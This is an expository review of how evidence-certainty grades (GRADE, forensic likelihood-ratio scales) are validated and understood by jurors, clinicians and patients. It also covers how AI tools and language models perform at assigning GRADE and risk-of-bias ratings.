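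Their other result is more troubling for GRADE. If weak evidence exaggerates benefits, the estimates should shift when the certainty rating changes, but on average they hardly moved, whether the rating rose (33 reviews) or fell (16). Ignoring direction, the odds ratio typically shifted by 12% when the rating rose, 21% when it fell and 13% when it stayed in the same half of the scale.

The estimates may not have had much room to move, though, because the originals contained 1,814 trials and the updates 2,403, so most of the evidence was probably the same. The comparison for falling ratings was also very imprecise. Djulbegovic and colleagues ask whether current methods of appraisal measure the quality of evidence properly, which seems the right question. They don't conclude that quality is unimportant.

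#### Is a grade a forecast?

GRADE's defenders can reply that a rating was never meant to predict whether an estimate will change. In *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (2017), Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, including Gartlehner, set out the threshold-based definition that GRADE now uses.

One of their examples is an imaginary treatment that prevents strokes in 1.3% of patients, with a confidence interval from 0.6% to 2.0%. If a reduction of 0.5% would be enough to justify treatment, the evidence is of high certainty. Suppose later trials bring the estimate down to 0.8%. That might count as a failure in a test of stability, but the rating would have been right, because 0.8% is still above 0.5%.

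The threshold can also depend on what a country can afford. Hultcrantz and colleagues describe a heart drug that may prevent one death a year per 100 patients. With the same evidence, a rich country might have high certainty that this benefit justifies the cost, while a poor country might have low certainty.

This definition is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the criticism. The American program whose guidance Gartlehner and colleagues tested defines its grades partly by how likely the findings are to remain stable, so they were testing a claim the program had made. GRADE's older wording also defined certainty in terms of stability, and reviewers still use it. *Virological outcomes of third-line antiretroviral therapy in a global context* (2024) defines high certainty as "Further research is very unlikely to change our confidence in the estimate of effect." *Effects of mindfulness-based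 digital health interventions on BMI and weight-related behaviours* (2026) uses a similar definition. An assistant that collected ratings from published reviews would mix grades with different meanings.

The newer definition is also testable if raters write down their threshold, since researchers could then check whether later trials put the effect on the predicted side. Djulbegovic and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this test, with the threshold at no effect. The direction of the effect changed in only six of 192 reviews (3%). That is good news for anyone who only wants to know whether a treatment helps, but it leaves very little variation for the grades to predict.

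### Forensic phrases and measured performance

Forensic scientists can test their grades more easily, because a researcher can fire two bullets from the same gun and know the right answer. In *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024) used data from an earlier test of 173 volunteer examiners. The examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases and gave one of five answers, from "elimination" through three kinds of "inconclusive" to "identification".

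To turn these answers into likelihood ratios, the researchers assumed that each examiner's judgment falls somewhere on a line from "different guns" to "same gun", and that four cut-offs determine the examiner's answer. For each pair of bullets, they fitted the bell curve that best reproduced the mix of answers. They then added up the curves for all the pairs that really came from one gun, did the same for the pairs from different guns, and scaled both totals to the same area. The likelihood ratio at any point on the line is the height of the same-gun curve divided by the height of the different-gun curve. They gave each pair the ratio at the centre of its own bell curve.

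These are some of the bullet pairs that did come from the same gun:

| Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| 39 | 13 | 0 | 22 |
| 35 | 5 | 0 | 129 |
| 36 | 1 | 1 | 5,106 |
| 26 | 0 | 0 | 117,563 |

In the first row, most examiners reported an identification for a pair whose likelihood ratio was only 5. For cartridge cases, the pairs that most examiners identified had ratios from 8 to about 800. The largest bullet ratios are less reliable than the small ones because they depend on the far tail of a fitted curve, where there are hardly any data.

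A simpler calculation gives similar results. Examiners made an identification for 77% of the bullet pairs from the same gun and 0.79% of the pairs from different guns, so an identification has an overall likelihood ratio of 97. The ratio for cartridge cases is 92.

A draft standard for firearms examiners equates "identification" with "extremely strong support". On the North American DNA scale, even "very strong support" means a likelihood ratio of more than a million. A ratio of 97 would count as "moderate support" on the Association of Forensic Science Providers' scale.

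Other researchers have used software to compare bullets and reported ratios from 10,000 to 10 billion. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey point out that those ratios measure the marks themselves, while their own figures measure how examiners interpret them. The marks may well contain more information than people can extract, but a jury that hears an examiner's opinion needs to know how reliable the examiner is.

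#### Faces

In their 2026 study of facial identification, Aggadi and colleagues applied the same method to four sets of tests.

| Source of the tests | Points on the answer scale | Highest ratio for two photos of the same person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology | 7 | 27 |
| European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, 2018 and 2022 | 11 | 50 |
| Ideal Innovations, 2021 to 2023 | 5 | 264 |
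| Collaborative Testing Services, 2024 | 5 | 506 |

The European tests allow the most direct comparison because their answer scale assigns each phrase a range of likelihood ratios. For the pair with the highest ratio, 50, more than half of the 60 examiners chose "extremely strong support", the top of the scale, and 93% chose a phrase that implied a ratio above 50. Across the pairs with ratios above 1, a median of 75% of examiners overstated the evidence. For a few pairs of the same person, the examiners' answers slightly favoured the wrong conclusion.

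The forensic scientist Geoffrey Morrison objected to the firearms study because pooled answers may not represent any individual examiner. The ratio for an "identification" could be much higher than 97 for a very good examiner and much lower for a poor one. Aggadi and colleagues replied that they wanted to test the phrases, not to produce ratios for particular examiners or cases. They accept the related problem that the answers aren't independent, because each examiner judged many pairs.

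The tests may also differ from ordinary casework. Some of the face tests deliberately used hard cases, such as masked or ageing faces, and Collaborative Testing Services warns against using its results to estimate examiners' accuracy. Easier cases would probably produce higher ratios. But the simple calculation for bullets doesn't depend on the bell curves, and for its ratio to rise from 97 to a million, the rate of false identifications would have to fall from about 1 in 130 to less than 1 in a million. Easier cases seem unlikely to account for all of that drop.

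As with GRADE, several independent opinions are much better than one. Individual firearms examiners made mistakes, but when the researchers ranked the pairs by everyone's combined answers, every pair from the same gun ranked above every pair from different guns.

### What agreement with humans can show about an AI assistant

Developers testing whether an assistant can assign GRADE ratings will usually compare its grades with published ones. Human raters make errors, so even a perfect assistant would not match all the published grades. Suppose every outcome has a correct grade, a human rater finds it 70% of the time, and the errors fall evenly on the other three grades. Two such raters would agree with each other on 52% of outcomes, and an assistant that was always right would agree with either of them on only 70%.

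An assistant can also exceed the ceiling by copying a rater's mistakes. If it reproduced one rater's grade 90% of the time and otherwise picked another grade at random, it would score 90% on agreement but be right about 64% of the time. A leaderboard based on agreement would rank it well above the assistant that made no errors.

Comparing the assistant with the average of several raters would remove much of the random noise, but not the errors that the raters share. Wu and colleagues' two groups had learned different systems, so an assistant that matched one group closely would have agreed very poorly with the other. Raw percent agreement can also mislead. In the GRADE group, 77% of the reviews got a low or very low rating, so a program that put every review in the lower half of the scale would be right 77% of the time with a kappa of zero.

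At a minimum, developers should report how often human raters agreed with each other on the same outcomes. A better test would follow Gartlehner and colleagues' design. Developers would give the assistant the evidence as it stood several years ago, have it state a threshold and a grade, and check which side of the threshold the later trials fall on. But a language model may have been trained on reports of those trials, so the test would have to use evidence that appeared after its training, and developers might wait years for the answer.

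## What clinicians, patients and jurors understand from a grade

A consistent and accurate grade can still mislead readers who don't understand it as the expert intended. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on mock jurors reading forensic evidence. When a phrase was meant to give mild support for guilt, some of those jurors took it as a reason to doubt guilt.

### When weak support counts against

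Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, gave 494 students and online workers a summary of a larceny trial in which an expert's evidence pointed to the defendant's guilt. The expert stated its strength either as a likelihood ratio or as the matching phrase from a verbal scale. According to Perkins, in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, people who read that a shoe mark was 4.5 times more likely if the suspect's shoe had made it became slightly more convinced of guilt, as they should. People who read the matching phrase, "weak or limited" support, became less convinced than they had been before reading the expert's evidence.

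Martire and colleagues call this the weak evidence effect. A second experiment, with 411 people, also included evidence that favoured the defendant. The effect was again clearest when the strength of the evidence was expressed in words, but it appeared only when the evidence was incriminating. The researchers think this may be because jurors expect a prosecution expert to present strong evidence, so weak evidence sounds like a failed attempt to do so.

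Courtroom expectations can't be the whole explanation, though. Brown University (2011) described experiments by the psychologists Fernbach and Sloman in which people chose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $30 if a prediction came true. People who first read a weak reason to believe the prediction, such as an endorsement for a candidate in a close race, were less willing to gamble than people who had read no reason.

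Martire and others then compared more formats, using a burglary case and 404 participants. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, a review of 17 papers, give the share of people who moved in the wrong direction after reading weak incriminating evidence:

| Format | Share showing the weak evidence effect |
| --- | --- |
| Phrase alone | 64% |
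| Mark on a line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
| Phrase with the full verbal scale and its number ranges | 32% |
| Number alone | 13% |

Showing readers the whole scale halved the problem, probably because they could see that "weak or limited" was still on the incriminating side. Showing only the number reduced the problem even more.

Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of appendicitis and then gets a test result with a likelihood ratio of 4.5. The result raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.125, so the chance of appendicitis is now 53%. If an AI assistant reported the result as "weak support for appendicitis", a doctor who made the same mistake as most of the mock jurors would put the chance below 20%. Doctors may well do better than jurors, but developers shouldn't assume so without testing it.

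### The same statistic for a shoe and for DNA

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, tested 541 American adults online. The participants read about a sexual assault in which the police had compared either DNA from the victim's bathroom tap or a shoeprint from the bathroom floor with the suspect. At first they learned that the comparison was inconclusive, and only 3.6% voted to convict. Then they read that it had produced a match, with the strength given in one of three formats:

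- a random match probability, such as "one in one hundred people" would match;
- a likelihood ratio of 100 or 1 million;
- a phrase, either "moderate support" or "very strong support".

After learning of the match, 24% of those who read about DNA voted to convict, compared with 10% of those who read about a shoeprint, although the expert used the same statistics for both. People evidently already had their own ideas about how good each kind of evidence could be.

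The effect of the format depended on how the researchers asked about guilt. Convictions rose with the strength of the evidence only when the expert gave a random match probability. When people gave their own number for the odds of guilt, those who read about DNA responded to its strength in every format, but those who read about a shoeprint did so only when they were given the random match probability. When people ticked a box on a 17-point scale, where each step multiplied the odds by about ten, the format made no detectable difference.

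The answer sheet also changed how much weight people seemed to give the evidence. On average, people using the 17-point scale treated DNA as if its likelihood ratio were about 100, and shoeprints as if theirs were about 10. Among those who wrote their own odds, the median was only 1.5, perhaps because few people spontaneously write a number with more than two digits.

#### Doubting the number for good reasons

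Someone who treats a ratio of 1 million as 100 may still have understood it. The expert had said under cross-examination that the figure covered only coincidental matches. A laboratory error or planted evidence could also incriminate an innocent person.

Thompson and Newman asked each participant to estimate all three risks and calculated how strong the evidence should look to someone with those beliefs. If M is the chance of a coincidental match, L the chance that the laboratory wrongly reports a match, and F the chance of a frame-up, the formula is

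LR = 1 / [F + M(1 − F) + L(1 − M)(1 − F)]

Suppose a juror accepts that the chance of a coincidence is one in a million, but thinks the laboratory makes this kind of mistake once in 100 cases and the police plant evidence once in 1,000. (These figures are invented.) The juror would then have good reason to use a likelihood ratio of about 91 instead of the expert's one million.

People who used the 17-point scale gave DNA evidence about as much weight as their own estimates implied, but they gave shoeprints too little. People who wrote their own odds gave both kinds of evidence far too little weight, with a median of 1.5 when their estimates of the risks implied about 98.

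If an AI assistant says it is 99.9% sure of a drug dose, but a pharmacist thinks there is a 2% chance that it misread the source, the pharmacist should be no more than about 98% sure of the dose. A study that tested comprehension by checking whether the pharmacist repeated "99.9%" would mark this good judgment as a misunderstanding.

#### Do words prevent the prosecutor's fallacy?

Thompson and Newman also asked participants whether statements interpreted the testimony correctly. Two of the statements contained a version of the prosecutor's fallacy, such as restating "the results are 100 times more likely if the DNA is Kelly's" as "it is 100 times more likely that the DNA is Kelly's". At least one of the two was accepted as correct by 86% of people who had read a likelihood ratio and 78% of those who had read a random match probability, but only 26% of those who had read a phrase. Participants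 rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7 on average, so asking users whether they understood a grade is a poor way to check that they did.

A later experiment by Bali, Martire and Edmond (2021) weakens this apparently strong argument for words. Morrison and colleagues report that, in that experiment, 84% of people who read phrases failed to spot the fallacy, compared with 93% of those who read likelihood ratios and 74% of those who read random match probabilities.

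The reviewers suspect that many participants agreed with whatever sounded like the testimony. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, people who read a likelihood ratio mostly mistakenly accepted the statement worded like one, while people who read a random match probability mostly accepted the other. Neither statement sounded much like "moderate support", which could explain why such phrases appeared to do so well.

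Researchers find far less of the fallacy when they ask people for their own odds before and after the evidence. In one such study, between 2% and 9% of people gave the answer the fallacy would produce. Training may also help. In a 1998 study, 69% of forensic medicine students accepted fallacious statements as correct, compared with 32% of forensic science students and 15% of criminal justice professionals. The medical students' result suggests that people with a scientific education can still misread a likelihood ratio.

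### Explaining the ratio, and reading the whole report

An explanation might help jurors who misread a likelihood ratio. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) tested this in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, using videos of an expert testifying about a voice recording. The expert gave a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000, and some participants also heard an explanation of what it meant and how to combine it with their earlier beliefs.

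The explanation barely helped. Excluding people whose starting odds were even, 7 of the 232 who heard it (3%) changed their odds by exactly the stated ratio, compared with 2 of the 272 who didn't (0.7%). The fallacy appeared in the answers of 13% of those who heard the explanation and 17% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The explanation may be partly to blame. Its first example started from even odds, where the correct answer and the fallacious one are the same number, so a viewer could have learned that the ratio *is* the answer. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000 would have made the difference obvious. The test is therefore fair to this script but provides only weak evidence about explanation in general.

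Charts have not helped people interpret likelihood ratios any better. In an earlier experiment, people were given a likelihood ratio of 25. When they saw only the number, the median interpretation was between 4.5 and 9. With a chart for converting prior probabilities into posterior ones, it was between 4.1 and 5.4.

Other research suggests that the format hardly matters. Kennedy and Champod cite an experiment by Bali and Martire (2025) in which people read a complete expert report instead of an isolated conclusion, and the format of the conclusion had no effect. Springer, summarizing research for an American forensic statistics centre, reports that how an expert words a match has little impact on jurors.

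#### Why the experiments disagree

Some of these experiments could not have detected what the others found. Bali and Martire tested only one strength of evidence, expressed as a ratio of 1,000, a 1-in-1,000 match probability or "strong" support. Because none of the evidence was weak, participants could not show the weak evidence effect. Participants also rated how much weight the whole report deserved, from 0 to 100, and in a long report the conclusion is only one of the things that affect that rating. The result is good news for an expert with strong evidence who is choosing between a number and a phrase, but it provides very little information about how people understand "weak or limited".

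A study's conclusion can also depend on which ratios it compares. Morrison and colleagues noticed that people seemed to react differently to ratios above and below a point somewhere between 100 and 450, but barely distinguished ratios on the same side of it. In one experiment, readers treated 5 and 55 much alike, and did the same with 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Martire's mock jurors likewise treated 450 and 495,000 as about equally incriminating. A researcher would therefore conclude that people respond to the strength of evidence after comparing 50 with 5 million, but not after comparing 5,500 with 5.5 million.

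The reviewers worked out this threshold after seeing the results, so it needs a proper test. If it holds up, most lay readers use only two levels of a seven-level verbal scale.

The way researchers collect answers can also create apparent misunderstandings. Someone who must answer in whole percentages between 1 and 99 can increase their odds by a factor of at most 9,801, by moving from 1% to 99%. Someone who starts at 50% can increase them by a factor of only 99. Neither could express the effect of a likelihood ratio of 1 million, however well they understood it. Many studies also asked about guilt when the expert had testified only about who left a trace. A participant may reasonably believe that the defendant left the shoeprint but didn't commit the crime.

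Morrison and colleagues conclude that the research doesn't yet show which format is best. They still recommend giving a number, with or without a phrase, and advise against phrases alone. Their advice is based partly on theory, since a phrase like "moderate support" has no fixed meaning until someone assigns it a range. None of the 17 papers tested phrases in the style now official in England and Wales, such as "much more probable", which at least have the structure of a likelihood ratio. None let participants discuss the evidence as a jury would.

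### How patients and clinicians read GRADE levels

A GRADE rating invites a different misreading. A patient may take "low certainty" to mean that the treatment probably doesn't work.

*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized experiments with 2,140 Americans in total. Everyone saw a graphic about how well eye protection reduces transmission of the virus. Some versions described the quality of the evidence as high, some as low, and some didn't mention it.

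People who saw the label "low" thought eye protection was less effective than people who saw no label did. They also trusted the information less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw no label would be more trusting about 57% of the time. In one of the two experiments, people who saw "low" were also less inclined to wear eye protection.

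The people who got no label responded much like those who read "high". This may be the most useful finding for anyone designing an assistant, because it means that when an assistant leaves out a low grade, readers assume the evidence is better than it is.

Thinking eye protection somewhat less effective after reading "low" seems reasonable, since poor studies often exaggerate benefits, although Djulbegovic and colleagues found that estimates hardly changed on average when their ratings changed. The result also doesn't demonstrate the weak evidence effect, because the researchers compared groups that had all seen the evidence. Those who read "low" may still have thought eye protection more effective than they did before the experiment.

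GRADE panels can also use symbols, with filled circles for certainty and arrows for recommendations. In *Symbols were superior to numbers for presenting strength of recommendations to health care consumers*, Akl, Maroun and colleagues (2007) report a randomized trial in which symbols conveyed the strength of recommendations better than a code of numbers and letters. The code was a weak comparison, because people are unlikely to guess what "2B" means. The advantage was also for the strength of recommendations, so it doesn't show that patients understand two filled circles out of four better than the word "low".

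People who use systematic reviews professionally seem to benefit when a table states an effect and its certainty together. Carrasco-Labra, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *Improving GRADE evidence tables part 1*, randomly assigned such readers to the standard table of results or a redesigned one, and those given the redesigned table understood the results better. The redesign made several changes at once, including adding a column that stated the effect and its certainty together in plain words, so the trial can't show how much GRADE's standard wording contributed.

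Few randomized studies seem to have tested whether a low rating changes what clinicians do. This matters when a panel gives firm advice based on very low certainty evidence, as the sepsis panel did when it recommended antibiotics within an hour for probable sepsis without shock. A doctor who read only "certainty: very low" might wait for more test results, contrary to the panel's advice. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing clinicians the same patient case and estimated effect, and varying only the rating and whether the recommendation appears next to it.

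Forensic trainers have seen something similar. Workshop slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, list "trash can" rules among the misuses of likelihood ratios. One such rule is to discard any finding in a low verbal category. The slides don't show how often this happens, but busy doctors may be tempted to dismiss low-rated evidence in the same way, and much of the evidence they rely on has a low rating.

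### When the assistant says it is unsure

Users of an AI assistant also have to decide whether to believe its answer. Researchers often report that expressing uncertainty reduces trust. That can be good or bad, depending on which answers people stop trusting.

Suppose a user would get 60% of questions right alone, and falls back on their own answer whenever they reject the assistant's. The table shows how often the user ends up with the right answer. (All the figures are invented, and the user's 60% is the same whether the assistant is right or wrong.)

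| How the assistant hedges | What the user accepts | Assistant right 50% of the time | Assistant right 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 90% of all answers | 51% | 92% |
| On every answer | 60% of all answers | 54% | 81% |
| Mostly on its errors | 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones | 69% | 93% |

Hedging every answer helps slightly when the assistant is often wrong, but does real harm when it is usually right. Hedging the answers most likely to be wrong helps in both cases. An experiment with an unreliable assistant can therefore make almost any warning look useful, and the result may not carry over to an assistant that is nearly always right.

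#### Clinicians and lawyers

The best-known clinical evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 clinicians from 41 countries diagnosed skin lesions with and without AI support. Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 77% when the software showed a probability for each possible diagnosis. The software supplied diagnoses as well as probabilities, so this large gain doesn't show how much the probabilities contributed.

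The researchers also deliberately made the software favour wrong diagnoses. Clinicians at every level of experience, including the experts, then became less accurate. Professionals evidently believe a stated probability whether or not it is accurate.

There seem to be no comparable experiments with lawyers. Lawyers may respond differently to a hedge than dermatologists do, because a lawyer can check a citation in a way that a dermatologist can't check a probability. A useful experiment would test whether "the authorities conflict" makes lawyers read the cases, and whether "70% confident" makes them skip them.

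#### Members of the public

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the answers less often, had less confidence in the engine, and got more questions right. They seemed to do better because they rejected more of the wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

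A GRADE statement such as "The evidence is of low certainty" may be less likely than "I'm not sure" to make a user check the answer, because it is an impersonal statement about studies.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, measured more directly how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants read the model's explanations and judged how likely its answers were to be right. With the model's ordinary explanations, they overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, participants estimated its accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

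This is the most encouraging result for graded language in an assistant because it shows users making good use of an informative hedge. The finding about length is a problem for anyone who hopes that adding reasons will make users more careful, because reasons make answers longer.

In *Effect of confidence and explanation on accuracy and trust calibration in AI-assisted decision making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing a model's confidence score helped people trust it at the right times but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. If the user doesn't know the answer either, a warning that the model is unsure doesn't give them a better one. A clinician who can look up the guideline is better placed to find one than a patient at home.

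### Matching the format to the reader

For jurors and judges, the evidence favours giving a number with the full scale beside it, especially when the finding is weak. For strong findings, a phrase may work about as well. Professional readers don't seem to mind likelihood ratios. In *Likelihood ratios in psychological expert opinion, and their reception by professional judges*, 39 Dutch judges rated a psychologist's report about as highly when it used them as when it considered only one hypothesis. These ratings don't show whether the judges understood the report, and Thompson and Newman's participants showed that readers can be confident without understanding.

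It may also help to tell readers how often the expert is right. *Diagnostic Information Versus Likelihood Ratios* (2022) compared likelihood ratios with information about performance and error rates, and the error rates led to better-calibrated judgments. Morrison and colleagues object that an error rate describes yes-or-no decisions and can't replace a likelihood ratio. Their objection is fair for voice comparisons, but many of an assistant's answers are yes-or-no decisions. For those, "right in 95 of 100 similar cases" is probably the clearest statement a developer could offer, if it is true.

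Clinicians reading about a treatment need the size of the effect, the GRADE level and the recommendation together, so that they don't mistake "very low" certainty for a recommendation against the treatment. The trial of redesigned evidence tables supports combining at least the first two. For a test result, the experiments with jurors suggest giving the likelihood ratio as a number, followed by the resulting probability for the patient. The clinician then doesn't have to do a calculation that very few people did correctly even after an explanation.

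Patients probably do best with a plain sentence that states the effect and the certainty together. The sentence should give the grade even when it is low, because readers who see no grade assume a high one. When the assistant doubts its own answer, a first-person warning has the best support, as long as it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

The evidence on lawyers is mostly about what they say they want. *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* reports interviews with American judges and defence lawyers. One judge said an opinion without its reasons amounts to "because I said it is". Reasons give a lawyer something to check, unlike a bare "70%". Nobody seems to have tested whether lawyers who get the reasons catch more of an AI assistant's mistakes.

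## Software that rates bodies of evidence

Readers need to see a grade even when it is low, but for many medical questions nobody has published a current one. An AI assistant would then have to work out the grade from the studies. This differs from naming a grade on request, which language models do badly. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) found that 22 downloadable models graded clinical claims no better than chance.

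Software that works through the evidence step by step does much better. Without human help, three recent systems matched the human overall rating for 55% to 69% of the evidence they graded. They handle numbers well and are weakest at assessing risk of bias.

### Getting the right numbers

The software first has to extract the results for one outcome from a set of trial reports. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to interpret text and ordinary code to calculate and apply rules. On ten reviews, it got every number right for 87% of 195 trial results.

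Choosing the right result can be harder than copying the number correctly. SELECT2, a trial of surgical clot removal after large strokes, reported both deaths in hospital and deaths within 90 days. The review needed the 90-day figures, but OpenHands, a general-purpose agent that Xie and colleagues tested for comparison, extracted the hospital figures.

| | Clot removal | Medical care alone | Risk ratio | Fewer deaths per 1,000 |
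| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In hospital (wrong) | 42 of 178 | 44 of 174 | 0.93 | 17 |
| Within 90 days (right) | 68 of 177 | 71 of 171 | 0.93 | 31 |

The risk ratios are identical, so a reviewer who glanced at the result might miss the mistake. But if the minimal important difference were 20 deaths per 1,000, one estimate would be above it and the other below.

Missing numbers are harder to catch than wrong ones. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a guideline-writing system in which two AI agents extract the same data and a person settles any differences. On 12 eye-care questions from NICE, England's guideline body, the extracted data were 98% accurate. All the remaining errors were omissions, which nobody noticed because the system only flags mismatches. On 20 questions from other specialties, omissions lowered accuracy to 81%.

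Pooling the numbers is routine arithmetic once they are correct, and so is most of the work of rating imprecision once someone has chosen a threshold. MetaRigor's code compares the confidence interval with the threshold and checks whether the trials enrolled enough people, without using the language model.

### Learning from old grades

An early approach was to train a program on grades that reviewers had already assigned. Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, collected 13,440 graded bodies of evidence from 2,252 Cochrane reviews. They used this dataset to train EvidenceGRADEr, a set of neural networks that predict the grade and the reasons for lowering it. The inputs included the number of participants, the confidence interval, the risk-of-bias judgments for each trial and parts of the review's text.

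EvidenceGRADEr found 92% of the cases that reviewers had marked down for risk of bias, although 32% of the cases it flagged were false alarms. It did almost as well on imprecision. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, was only 0.3 to 0.4 for inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias. Reviewers rarely lower a rating for these three reasons, so the program had few examples to learn from. Its F1 score for the overall four-level grade was 0.5.

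Even that may overstate its ability, because the text it received included the authors' conclusions and the plain-language summary, where Cochrane authors are supposed to use GRADE's standard wording for each level. A classifier could learn to recover the grade from those words without assessing any evidence.

A program that imitates old grades can't show how a rating would change under a different threshold, because it never applies one. It also learns from any inconsistencies in the reviewers' grades, such as the two cholera vaccine ratings that are hard to reconcile.

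### Fixed rules and things that software can count

The 2025 paper *Toward automating GRADE classification* introduces URSE, a program that takes the opposite approach by applying fixed rules to values it extracts from a review. On 115 Cochrane reviews of randomized trials, URSE gave the same grade as human evaluators 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. It was 97% accurate on imprecision, 90% on inconsistency, 98% on the quality of the review's methods, and 73% on risk of bias.

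If errors in the four parts were independent and any one error made the grade wrong, the grade would be right 62% of the time, which is very close to the actual figure. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that errors in judging risk of bias mainly limit URSE's accuracy. If URSE judged that part perfectly, the same calculation would give 86%.

The high scores are less impressive than they look because URSE replaces some judgments with counts. For imprecision, it uses the number of participants. The number needed depends on how common the outcome is, so plenty of participants for one outcome can be far too few for another. The count also doesn't reflect the choice of threshold, which determined whether the steroid evidence for pneumonia lost a level.

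URSE measures inconsistency with the I² statistic, which would have been misleading for the knee-replacement painkiller. It assesses methods with AMSTAR, a checklist for how well a systematic review was conducted, so a good review of poor trials can score well. None of the four parts covers indirectness, so the scores don't show whether URSE would detect that Shanchol's rating had been applied to Euvichol-Plus.

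An advantage of counting is that anyone can repeat the calculation and see why the program lowered a rating. But URSE's 97% accuracy on imprecision probably means that it is good at finding the number of participants, which is only part of what a rater needs to know.

#### Is a kappa of 0.44 as good as a person?

It looks that way. Two of Hartling and colleagues' reviewers got exactly 0.44 on the bronchiolitis evidence, and the figures for single raters elsewhere ran from 0.38 to about 0.56. But the comparison isn't like for like:

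- The human figures come from people grading independently. Cochrane ratings are usually agreed between several authors, which removes some random error and makes them easier to match.
- URSE graded only meta-analyses of randomized trials, and people also agree more on those than on mixed evidence.
- Some of the human figures are intraclass correlations, which give partial credit for near misses.
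- URSE applies an adapted version of GRADE, so it may sometimes disagree with a reviewer just because its rules are different.

The first two points favour URSE, the third favours the humans, and the fourth counts against URSE. A fair test would have URSE and two people independently grade the same outcomes.

#### The official tool

The GRADE Working Group is also starting with rules. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's planned official tool, GRADErater. The developers used the group's guidance to write decision rules for each GRADE domain, and GRADE experts validated them. The rules cover comparisons of two treatments and network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once.

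The project's seven principles include human oversight, transparency and compliance with current guidance. A first version is online, and the developers are evaluating its rules and interface. After that, they plan to revise it, present it to the Working Group and seek formal approval. Generative AI features and a link to GRADEpro, the group's existing software, would come later.

Writing the rules first seems sensible because users can then point to any rule they disagree with. But until the group approves the tool, an assistant advertised as "using GRADE" is using somebody's own interpretation of it. Other tools are at a similar stage. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026), a review of studies up to February 2025, found 12 tools, half of which were still experimental and needed human oversight.

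### Risk of bias

Researchers have tested language models on risk of bias more than on any other GRADE domain, mostly with two Cochrane tools. Reviewers using RoB 1 directly judge whether a trial has a low, unclear or high risk of each kind of bias. RoB 2, published in 2019, has 22 narrower questions for reviewers to answer. A published algorithm turns the answers into judgments on five kinds of bias and then an overall judgment.

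The early tests used models that are now well out of date. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's judgments with published Cochrane judgments. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on only the methods section of each trial. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three trained reviewers. The reviewers took 31.5 minutes per trial, and the model took 1.9.

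Two tests came out in November 2026. In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a small open model, on 4,321 past judgments. Xie and colleagues tested MetaRigor with newer models on seven reviews.

| Test | Model | Trials and tool | Agreement by type of bias | Overall agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
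| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues (history) | Claude 2 | 100, RoB 2 | Best on outcome measurement, 71% | 41% |
| Rose and colleagues (history) | ChatGPT-4o | 75, RoB 1 | Randomization, 79% | 51% |
| Huang, Lai and colleagues (history) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40, RoB 2 | Randomization 85%, deviations from treatment 55% or 65%, missing data 84%, measurement 76%, selective reporting 94% | 65% or 70% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma 2 with extra training | 24, RoB 1 | 73% to 74% across six types | None given |
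| Xie and colleagues | MetaRigor | 32 trial results, RoB 2 | 71% across five types | 63% |

(Huang, Lai and colleagues have two figures in places because a review can ask about the effect of being assigned to a treatment or the effect of sticking to it.)

The lag between testing and publication makes the literature look more current than it is. Lai, Lin and Liu published *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* in September 2026 but ran the study between December 2024 and February 2025.

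#### Agreement that anyone could get

Percentages like these need a baseline. In Rose and colleagues' sample, the human reviewers rated 53 of the 75 trials as high risk. A program that always answered "high" would have agreed with them on 71%, well above ChatGPT's 51%. In Li and colleagues' test, 110 of the 161 judgments were "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 68%, not far behind the trained model. Both programs would be useless, with a kappa of zero.

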